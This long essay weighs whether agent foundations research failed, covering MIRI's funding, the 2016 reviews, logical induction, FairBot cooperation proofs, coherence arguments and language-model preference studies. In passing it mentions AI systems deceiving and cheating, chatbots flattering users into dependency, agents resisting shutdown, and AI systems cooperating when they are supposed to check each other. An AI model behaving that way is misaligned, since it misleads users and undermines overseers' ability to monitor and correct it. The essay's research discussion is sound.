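Even with patient funders, language models would probably have drawn researchers towards experiments. In 2015, researchers who wanted to study how an advanced AI behaves had no such system to test. Now a student can ask a model to deceive someone, change its training, and examine its internals to see what changed, within a few weeks.

People who run experiments also find out when they are wrong. One critic of theory called the lack of reliable feedback its central difficulty, because a theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics without any sign of whether it will be useful. A newcomer can reasonably prefer experiments for this reason without having an opinion on whether theorems about agency are possible. Skills also favor experiments, since many computer science graduates have trained a neural network but few know the mathematics that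 Wentworth thinks the hard problems require.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued in 2017 that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. He was defending deep learning against the charge that it was alchemy, but the example also suggests a more favorable view of the move away from alignment theory. Steam engineers weren't rejecting thermodynamics, and their engines gave later theorists something to explain.

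Some of the people who moved were rejecting agent foundations. One reply to Wentworth called it "a castle in the clouds" and said the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* extends the doubt to the mathematical explanations that Christiano pursued at the Alignment Research Center. It argues that progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, so progress in alignment probably will too. If this judgement about which methods work is right, it counts against much more than agent foundations.

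Researchers' attraction to language models can't be completely separated from their opinions about theory. But the headcount up to 2023 looks more like the result of that attraction than of a rejection of theory, since there is no sign that many theorists left.

### When a grant decision is evidence about the research

Funders' reasons are more informative than the amounts they give. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's approach on its merits, although it was comparing the approach with other directions that looked better. It also found the work difficult to evaluate. A funder who can't tell good theory from bad will hesitate over both, so this hesitation is evidence about the funder rather than the theory. One reply to Wentworth argued that the problem is general, since nobody has a good way to choose whom to fund if the best work produces no visible results for years.

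Funders' decisions may also be linked. *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, from a platform that gives individuals a budget to donate, says that public comments by two of these donors probably helped a research group called Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two grants obtained this way aren't independent endorsements, and two refusals could be linked in the same way. *Regranting in 2026* adds that grantmakers' knowledge is limited by their contacts, locations and expertise. A theorist outside those circles may get no funding because the grantmakers have never heard of the work.

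The opinion that led MIRI to close its team may also have influenced the 2025 round. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main group. The fund published only group totals, so outsiders can't tell how either of them rated their former colleagues. MIRI was the charity due to receive half of the grant to Eisenstat's programme, which got more from that group than from any other. That support suggests that not everyone in the group thought the research was worthless.

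An applicant's income could depend heavily on who was judging that year. The main group of evaluators recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, while a group of three evaluators focused on freedom recommended $1 million. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the evaluators estimated the value of each extra dollar, and one group may have added little where another had already given plenty.

In November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, Open Philanthropy gave the centre $1.25 million over two years and described its focus as techniques that could work in existing machine learning systems and scale to future ones. Some of the centre's staff were then working on evaluations, so the grant wasn't purely for theory. But a funder with strong reservations about MIRI's agenda was willing to support mathematical work closer to real networks. Open Philanthropy seems to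 have objected to agent foundations in particular, and perhaps to how far it was from existing AI. That objection doesn't support premise 4, which extends the judgement to all theoretical alignment.

The effect of MIRI's own closure went beyond the loss of its budget. A researcher MIRI had once supported wrote that when the institute "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If funders and students were among them, the later shortage of money and recruits resulted partly from MIRI's decision, and treating the two as separate evidence of failure would partly count the same evidence twice.

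The most direct test would be to offer people who left agent foundations several years' salary to return, at their present pay and with no papers required. If most accepted, money and deadlines had been keeping them away. If most refused, their reasons would matter, because having something better to do is much weaker evidence of a dead end than having tried everything and concluded that it can't work. AFFINE drew thirty participants for a month, which is too short to show whether they would stay.

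Demski and Eisenstat continued their research after they lost their jobs, so losing a salary didn't make them stop. We know much less about why other people stopped. Two of Wentworth's readers urged researchers to write up their failures, because if only successes are published, no one can tell which problems people found too hard and which they left because they got bored or stopped being paid. If a researcher who stopped published what she tried and where she got stuck, other people could check whether the obstacle was real.

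## What has the work produced, and is it little enough to count against it?

Agent foundations researchers have proved theorems that answer some of the questions they started with, but no safety method for a deployed AI system appears to be based on these theorems. Whether that is a poor result depends on how good the theorems are and how much work went into them.

### Prices for unproved statements

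Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners have limited time to think, so they need a different rule for statements they could settle in principle but haven't yet.

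*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices.

A trader here is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. It is efficient if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible gains and losses on each day are those under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the prover hasn't yet ruled out. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

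For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover takes until day 100 to prove it. By then, a trader that buys one share a day has spent $50 on shares worth $100. It gains another 50 cents a day forever and never has more than $50 at risk, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce prices that meet the standard. This is difficult because traders react to today's prices while the program is still choosing them. For example, a statement might claim that its own price today is below 50 cents. It is true at any lower price, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one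 price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The program combines more and more traders into one, with a budget for each, and every day finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Many properties follow from the standard, and most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could exploit them. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that, in general, a trader could exploit any pattern that an efficient program could spot and that the prices fail to reflect, so the prices must come to reflect it.

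This lets the prices become accurate before proofs are found. If an efficient program can list infinitely many provable statements, the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1, even if its proof is far too long for the prover to have found by then. The prices are also well calibrated. For example, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

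The market can also price statements about its own prices. When statements claim that their own price today is below 80 cents, their prices converge on 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. Today's price for a statement also approaches today's expectation of its later price. This form of self-trust matters for an agent that has to rely on conclusions it will reach only after more thought.

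Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can compute a bound on how long its probabilities take to become good. It also doesn't choose actions, or even which questions to work on next.

Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of the five-dollar bill either, because a logical inductor also ends up giving a probability of zero to an action that the agent provably won't take. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that its answers about such an action are sensible before then. They hoped people would build practical versions with simple traders in narrow domains, but nobody had tested this as of 2016.

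### How two programs can agree to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s game theorists described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but it defects against any program that differs from it by even one comma.

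*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

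It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. If each simulated the other, they would never finish. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "the system contains a proof of P", the theorem is that whenever the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The proof, which builds on an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, is short:

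1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so the system proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

So the proofs that the two programs search for exist, and both programs cooperate. They don't need to share any code, and they can even use somewhat different formal systems.

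A real program can't search forever for a proof. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the Journal of Symbolic Logic published the theorem in 2019. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), two FairBots with a large enough limit on proof length cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show that players would choose to submit FairBots.

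One flaw in FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues then looked for a sense in which some such program is the best, but found several obstacles to any useful definition of "best".

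### How players can predict each other

Rational players in a repeated game have to predict opponents who are predicting them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players learn to do this, and end up close to an equilibrium, if each gives positive probability to what the others are really doing, a condition they called a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to satisfy. If each player considers a certain list of strategies, the best response to that list may be more complicated than anything on it. The opponents are playing best responses too, so their real strategies may be missing from the list, just as the true world is missing from Emmy's list of possible worlds. For more than twenty years, game theorists found only small classes of strategies that avoided this problem, along with several proofs that other classes couldn't.

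*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Such a program could ask what it is about to output and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions at random. If it answers "0" or "1" with equal probability, the program also outputs each with equal probability, so the oracle's answers have the same probabilities as the program's outputs.

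With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. In a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play an approximate equilibrium. Players who don't know the rules, or even that they have opponents, can still reach one by picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, acting on it for a while, then picking again. The second result had appeared in a 2016 conference paper, but Wyeth and colleagues say that paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

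They also show that a program can approximate the strategies as closely as desired, although it can never report how close it is. The most questionable assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people, but more plausible for one agent predicting itself, and perhaps for people who share a culture.

Recent work has also defined the limits of older theories more precisely. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, and the obvious fix is to have it predict its actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that it can fail even in a world that only copies back the agent's last action, if an adversary chooses the actions. But after a standard rescaling of the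 probabilities, the modified agent does learn any deterministic world. It isn't known whether the failure would occur when the agent chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles offer a better and "perhaps underappreciated" approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power and so can't yet describe an agent that improves itself.

### The other frameworks

Löb's theorem leads FairBots to cooperate with each other, but it is an obstacle to self-improvement. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that reasons the same way. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which is □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved all of these would prove every statement, including the false ones. So the agent can approve only successors with weaker proof systems, and each generation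 has to be weaker than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, and research on tiling agents tries to get around it.

| Framework | Question | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | How can an agent trust a successor that reasons as well as it does? | Look for forms of self-trust that Löb's theorem allows |
| Cartesian frames | Where does an agent end and its world begin? | Describe a situation as a table of the agent's options against the world's, and compare different ways of drawing the boundary |
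| Finite factored sets | Can data reveal what came before what, if nobody has chosen the variables in advance? | Split a set of possible worlds into independent factors, and infer order in time from those |
| Infra-Bayesianism | How should an agent learn if the true world isn't on its list? | Use sets of probability distributions, and choose what does best in the worst case |

These frameworks are harder to assess than the theorems about prices and FairBots. Proving a theorem answers a question, but a framework is useful only if people later use it to answer questions they couldn't answer before.

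### What became of the original problems?

Before the 2016 reviews of MIRI's work, Yudkowsky used the off switch to illustrate how progress on a safety problem should go (Soares, 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). People first joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. They then recognise a precise open problem, solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with real machine learning. By this standard, the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda have reached quite different stages.

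| Problem in the 2014 agenda | Main results | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved statements | Logical induction | Largely solved for an ideal reasoner, with no practical method |
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | Reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames | Reformulated, and partly solved with unlimited computing power |
| Choosing between actions | FairBot, several proposed decision theories | Open, because there is no agreed account of actions the agent won't take |
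| Trusting a successor | Work on tiling agents, self-trust in logical inductors | Partly solved |
| Allowing people to correct or shut down the agent | Partial proposals, some of which turned out to be flawed | Open |
| Learning what people value | Little | Open |

The pattern of results doesn't favour the programme, because the best ones are about reasoning, while the two problems closest to safety are the least solved. The 2014 agenda gives a reason for this order, since a designer who can't describe good reasoning will struggle to describe an agent that reasons well and also accepts correction. But it means that the top half of the table contains no result that would make an AI system safer today, and the bottom half contains only partial proposals.

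Soares and Fallenstein were more confident of progress than of full solutions. Twelve years later, one of the six problems has something close to a full solution in idealised form.

### Who else uses the results?

The best evidence of outside interest comes from Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. It takes the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant, and calls reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction". The agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies of the same AI system can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reading each other's code, whereas FairBot has to read its opponent's. The group includes Hutter, who also works with Wyeth, so the interest isn't entirely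 independent. But most of its members have no connection to MIRI, and they needed the oracle for their proofs.

Other researchers have taken up FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) starts from FairBot's logic but replaces the proof search with language models that interpret the other player's program approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit programs to play against each other, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept and reports that researchers have formalised this kind of game in Lean, with an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs.

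None of this amounts to a safety method. Cooperation between AI systems can even be dangerous if the systems are supposed to check each other. Garrabrant and colleagues compared logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Nobody can run that either, but its basic idea of weighing the predictions of many predictors is now common in machine learning. They hoped logical induction would have a similar influence, but it has shown little sign of that so far. Researchers have barely begun to study whether any of the theorems apply to language models.

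### The reviews of 2016

The most careful outside assessment came before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Four dealt with reasoning about unproved statements and one with systems that reason about themselves.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, the last two of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the three finished papers.

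The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a form of self-reference into a theorem prover. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The advisers judged all the reviewed work together to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

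Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very valuable if MIRI pursued it well. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic, but he had also worked on several of MIRI's earlier results.

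Soares agreed with much of the criticism and wrote that the two finished papers on unproved statements weren't particularly compelling on their own. One showed how to make probabilities respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two incompatible statements add up to at most 1. The other showed how to learn from observed frequencies, as with the digits of π. The simple methods for the two tasks conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

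Logical induction was the fifth result, but nobody had written it up yet. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Logical induction was the subject of the favourable review that preceded Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017. Soares had also proposed the 2016 paper on grains of truth, and expected reviewers to like it better than most of the others, but it wasn't among the five. So the outside reviewers never assessed logical induction or the grains of truth paper, two of MIRI's best results from those years.

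Soares had also predicted the reviews, giving the paper on logical relations a 60% chance of being judged mediocre by an outside reviewer and 20% each for good and bad. MIRI said in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, their reaction is very weak evidence about the progress. But this defence is more convincing for the review of a professor who read one paper than for the views of Dewey or the advisers, who had long discussions with MIRI's staff. Soares was wrong about the theorem-proving paper, giving it only a 10% chance of a good outside review.

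Yudkowsky's defence is harder to test. Before the reviews, he wrote that ideas useful for safe AI will probably have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem will think they were easy to find. On this view, a difficult proof is often a sign the researchers are still confused. He may be right, but then we should expect the work to look unimpressive whether it succeeded or failed, and MIRI needs some other way to show which happened.

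One adviser objected that a theorem about what happens in the limit allows a system to be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing power. The adviser preferred work like fixing a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how good its situation was. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected the machine learning community to do it anyway.

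Soares thought the underlying disagreement was instead about how hard it is to align advanced AI without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI arrives first. The hope that it could looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then. The reviews assessed the papers, so they couldn't settle how hard it is to align AI without understanding its reasoning.

### How much work went into this?

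Producing few results counts against a research agenda only if many people worked on it for a long time. Nobody has published a total of the time researchers have spent on agent foundations, but a rough estimate is possible.

In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for 13 to 17 researchers, including supporting ones, or a little over four per million dollars. At that rate, the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015 suggests about seven researchers. From 2017 MIRI worked mainly on other things, so its agent foundations team was between a few people and the ten in McAleese's headcount. McAleese's figures for the other organisations average about five people a year from 2017, and the lower figure below allows for fewer.

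| Where and when | Researchers at a time | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013–2016 | 4–7 | 16–28 |
| MIRI, 2017 to mid-2024 | 3–10 | 23–75 |
| Elsewhere, 2017–2025 | 2–5 | 18–45 |
| Total | | 57–148 |

The total is therefore roughly 60 to 150 researcher-years, which may be too low because it leaves out most independent researchers and academics. Even so, at the size McAleese estimated for 2025, the whole technical AI safety field does that much work every one to three months.

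If we count the three results and the three newer frameworks as six major outputs, researchers produced one for every 10 to 25 person-years of work. That isn't obviously bad for basic mathematics, but the count depends heavily on what we call major. The 2016 reviews suggest lower productivity. MIRI's researchers did about 11 person-years of work in the 18 months under review, and the advisers judged the output equivalent to one to three years of a student's work. However, the five submissions were only part of MIRI's output, and the selection favoured newer staff.

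MIRI's secrecy also distorts the rate, because the estimate includes years of work whose results MIRI kept private. If half of MIRI's agent foundations work between 2017 and 2024 produced no public results, the published results came from about 45 to 110 researcher-years.

The work MIRI kept private probably consists of failed attempts and half-finished ideas rather than great theorems. MIRI published Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism during the same period, so it was willing to release at least some good work. The failed attempts would still be useful evidence, because they could show whether researchers kept meeting the same obstacle or tried a few things and moved on.

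The sooner we should have expected agent foundations to produce a usable safety method, the more the lack of one counts against it. As in the calculation about MIRI's closure, we can start from a 30% chance that agent foundations is sound, but count researcher-years instead of calendar years and assume that a sound agenda has the same chance of producing its first usable method in each researcher-year.

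| Work a sound agenda needs on average | 30% becomes, after 60 researcher-years without a method | After 150 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 researcher-years | 11% | 2% |
| 500 researcher-years | 28% | 24% |

Someone who expected a small team to solve the problem should have lost nearly all confidence by now, but someone who expected it to take 500 researcher-years, which is less than the field now puts in in a single year, has barely any reason to change their mind. MIRI was a small team that hoped to finish before powerful AI arrived, so the record is strong evidence against its original plan but much weaker evidence against the idea that the problems have solutions.

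Other theories have taken far longer to become useful. George Boole published an algebra of logic in 1854, and engineers had little use for it until 1937, when Claude Shannon showed that it described switching circuits. But people remember Boole because his algebra proved useful, so the example shows only that such delays happen.

The grain of truth problem is a closer comparison. Kalai and Lehrer posed it in 1993, and the best-known results of the next 12 years were proofs that particular approaches couldn't work. The first broad solution came in 2016 and the full one in 2025, and both depended on a tool that MIRI's researchers and Christiano had invented for a different purpose. Someone judging the problem by its results in 2005 would have had good reason to call it hopeless. The full solution is still a theorem about ideal players, though, and nobody has yet used it to build anything.

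## Did language models refute its assumptions?

Even if every theorem in agent foundations is correct, the theorems may describe a kind of AI that nobody is building. This argument for failure is stronger than the inference from decline, because it would apply even if the field had thousands of theorists:

1. Agent foundations models advanced AI as an ideal agent with fixed goals.
2. The most capable AI systems are neural networks that learned from human text, and then from feedback and rewards.
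3. Theorems about ideal agents tell us little about such networks.
4. Therefore, agent foundations tells us little about the AI that people need to align.

Premise 2 is true. Premise 1 fits much of the research, though logical induction is about beliefs and doesn't need goals. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. People who accept it usually think that agent foundations depends on at least one of three assumptions: that people would design powerful AI from parts they understood, that capable systems tend towards coherent goals, or that a theory of agents can leave out how the agents are built. Any of these could be false while the others are true.

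### Designing AI from understood parts

MIRI's leaders were wrong about how people would build powerful AI. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) points out that the systems Yudkowsky described in the 2000s were hand-coded. Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and later admitted this was a mistake.

Soares and Fallenstein pursued MIRI's agenda partly because they feared that people wouldn't understand the AI they built, so the agenda didn't depend on predicting that they would. Language models did undermine the plan to use the theory to build aligned AI from scratch, because companies have built very capable systems without any such theory and aren't waiting for one. Open Philanthropy's advisers had anticipated this problem in 2016.

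Researchers can still try to apply the theory to trained networks, as Ngo wants to, but that is harder. Suppose someone proved that agents with a certain kind of goal never resist being shut down. The designer of a hand-built agent could program in such a goal. Someone with a trained network would first have to find out what goals it has, if any, and then change them without causing other damage. Nobody can reliably do either. The theorem would still be true, but it would be much less useful until experimental work on networks showed how to do both.

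### Did MIRI's case depend on the kind of AI?

Collier was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Collier complains that their conclusions haven't changed at all, even though the technology has changed completely. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, and expected its values to shift suddenly as it rapidly improved itself. In the book, he and Soares instead emphasise that companies grow AI through training, which they see as a reason to expect strange values.

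Collier argues that if the danger comes from the nature of superintelligence, facts about training are irrelevant. If they are relevant, the book should also consider those that weaken its case. For example, today's models learn from text that is full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. Some flatter their users into dependency, and flattery is profitable because it keeps users coming back.

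A MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave a very different account, in which Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build superintelligence. The employee said the conclusion never depended on whether AI was hand-coded or built with deep learning. It depended on how powerful the system was and how precisely anyone could pin down its real goals. In the employee's view, pinning them down would be very hard even with a machine whose parts people thoroughly understood, and deep learning makes it harder. The employee compared this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. A player can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

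Another participant in that discussion objected that the book's near-certainty about extinction would be unjustified if neural networks turned out to think much as people do, or to differ from people in harmless ways. So the argument has to assume something about how the technology works.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* also defends the book, but mostly discusses how fast AI will improve. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe that studying current systems can't teach us anything about superintelligence. *Contra Collier* replies that they consider such work insufficient rather than irrelevant, because people would get only one attempt at aligning a system that could take over the world.

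The employee may be right about the danger, but that would not support the case for agent foundations. Superintelligence could be hard to align whatever it is made of, even if no useful theorems about it hold that generally. In 2024, MIRI's leaders still believed in this difficulty, but they had too little hope in research on such theorems to keep the agent foundations team.

If the employee is right that hand-coded AI and trained AI would both have led to the same conclusion, then the arrival of language models doesn't support that conclusion either. The employee does think recent signs of deception and cheating in AI systems bear out MIRI's predictions. But if such behaviour counts in favour of MIRI's view, then good behaviour in similar situations has to count at least a little against it.

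### The coherence argument

Suppose a system prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. If it starts with the apple, a trader can sell it the cherry, then the banana, then the apple again. The system now has what it started with, minus three cents. The trader can repeat this until the system runs out of money, so people call this a money pump.

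Money pumps are the intuition behind a popular argument that advanced AI will have coherent goals. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument's first premise is that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will act as if they were maximising expected utility. People often add that such agents will seek power and resist being shut down.

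People usually say that "coherence theorems" prove the first step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the theorems they cite and found that none of them says this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
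- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Other theorems on the list do, but some restrict only an agent's beliefs, and another assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

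Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they might still have no preference, because the egg and the album are too different to compare so finely. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap can't be maximising expected utility.

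There is a money pump for agents like this too. Suppose the agent can have the egg and a dollar, or give them up for the album. It has no preference between the two options, so it might take the album. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up with the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that an agent with this rule is safe from every money pump for completeness, and that if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead, it never has to act against its preferences.

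One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the essay wrong and thought it needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing coherence arguments. Another defender uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Such theorems exist, but they don't justify the step Thornley objects to, from "advanced AI won't waste resources" to "advanced AI will maximise expected utility".

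Another objection is that acting like a maximiser may mean very little. If an outcome can be an entire history of the universe, then a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. The argument works only if outcomes are things such as money or energy, and then someone has to show that the AI cares about them.

The more modest claim that survives is that training or self-improvement might remove some inconsistencies from capable systems, because those inconsistencies hurt performance. How many inconsistencies are removed depends on the system and the situations it encounters, and can't be determined by mathematics alone.

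Thornley's objection is itself a piece of theory, so it isn't an argument against doing theory. It may even help with the shutdown button, because an agent with a preferential gap between being shut down now and later might have no reason to give anything up to get either.

### Consistent choices in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the options in both orders because models often favour whichever comes first.

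They then looked for a single ranking that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and its utility varies randomly around that average with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the size of the gap into a probability. The better this formula fits, the more coherent the preferences.

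It fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the fruit. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Nobody would have chosen some of the preferences on purpose. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

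These results suggest that language models are closer to the agents in the coherence argument than premise 3 implies. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, and a system can answer questions consistently without trying to bring anything about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect the work models produce. They used the same method on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of AI judges compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

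| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, even though the models had room to improve, as a plain appeal for effort made their work better. The models might have recognised that the sponsor didn't exist, in which case even a perfect maximiser would have ignored the prize. But harmful prizes made their work worse, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid helping harmful causes. The experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking in a questionnaire doesn't by itself amount to a goal.

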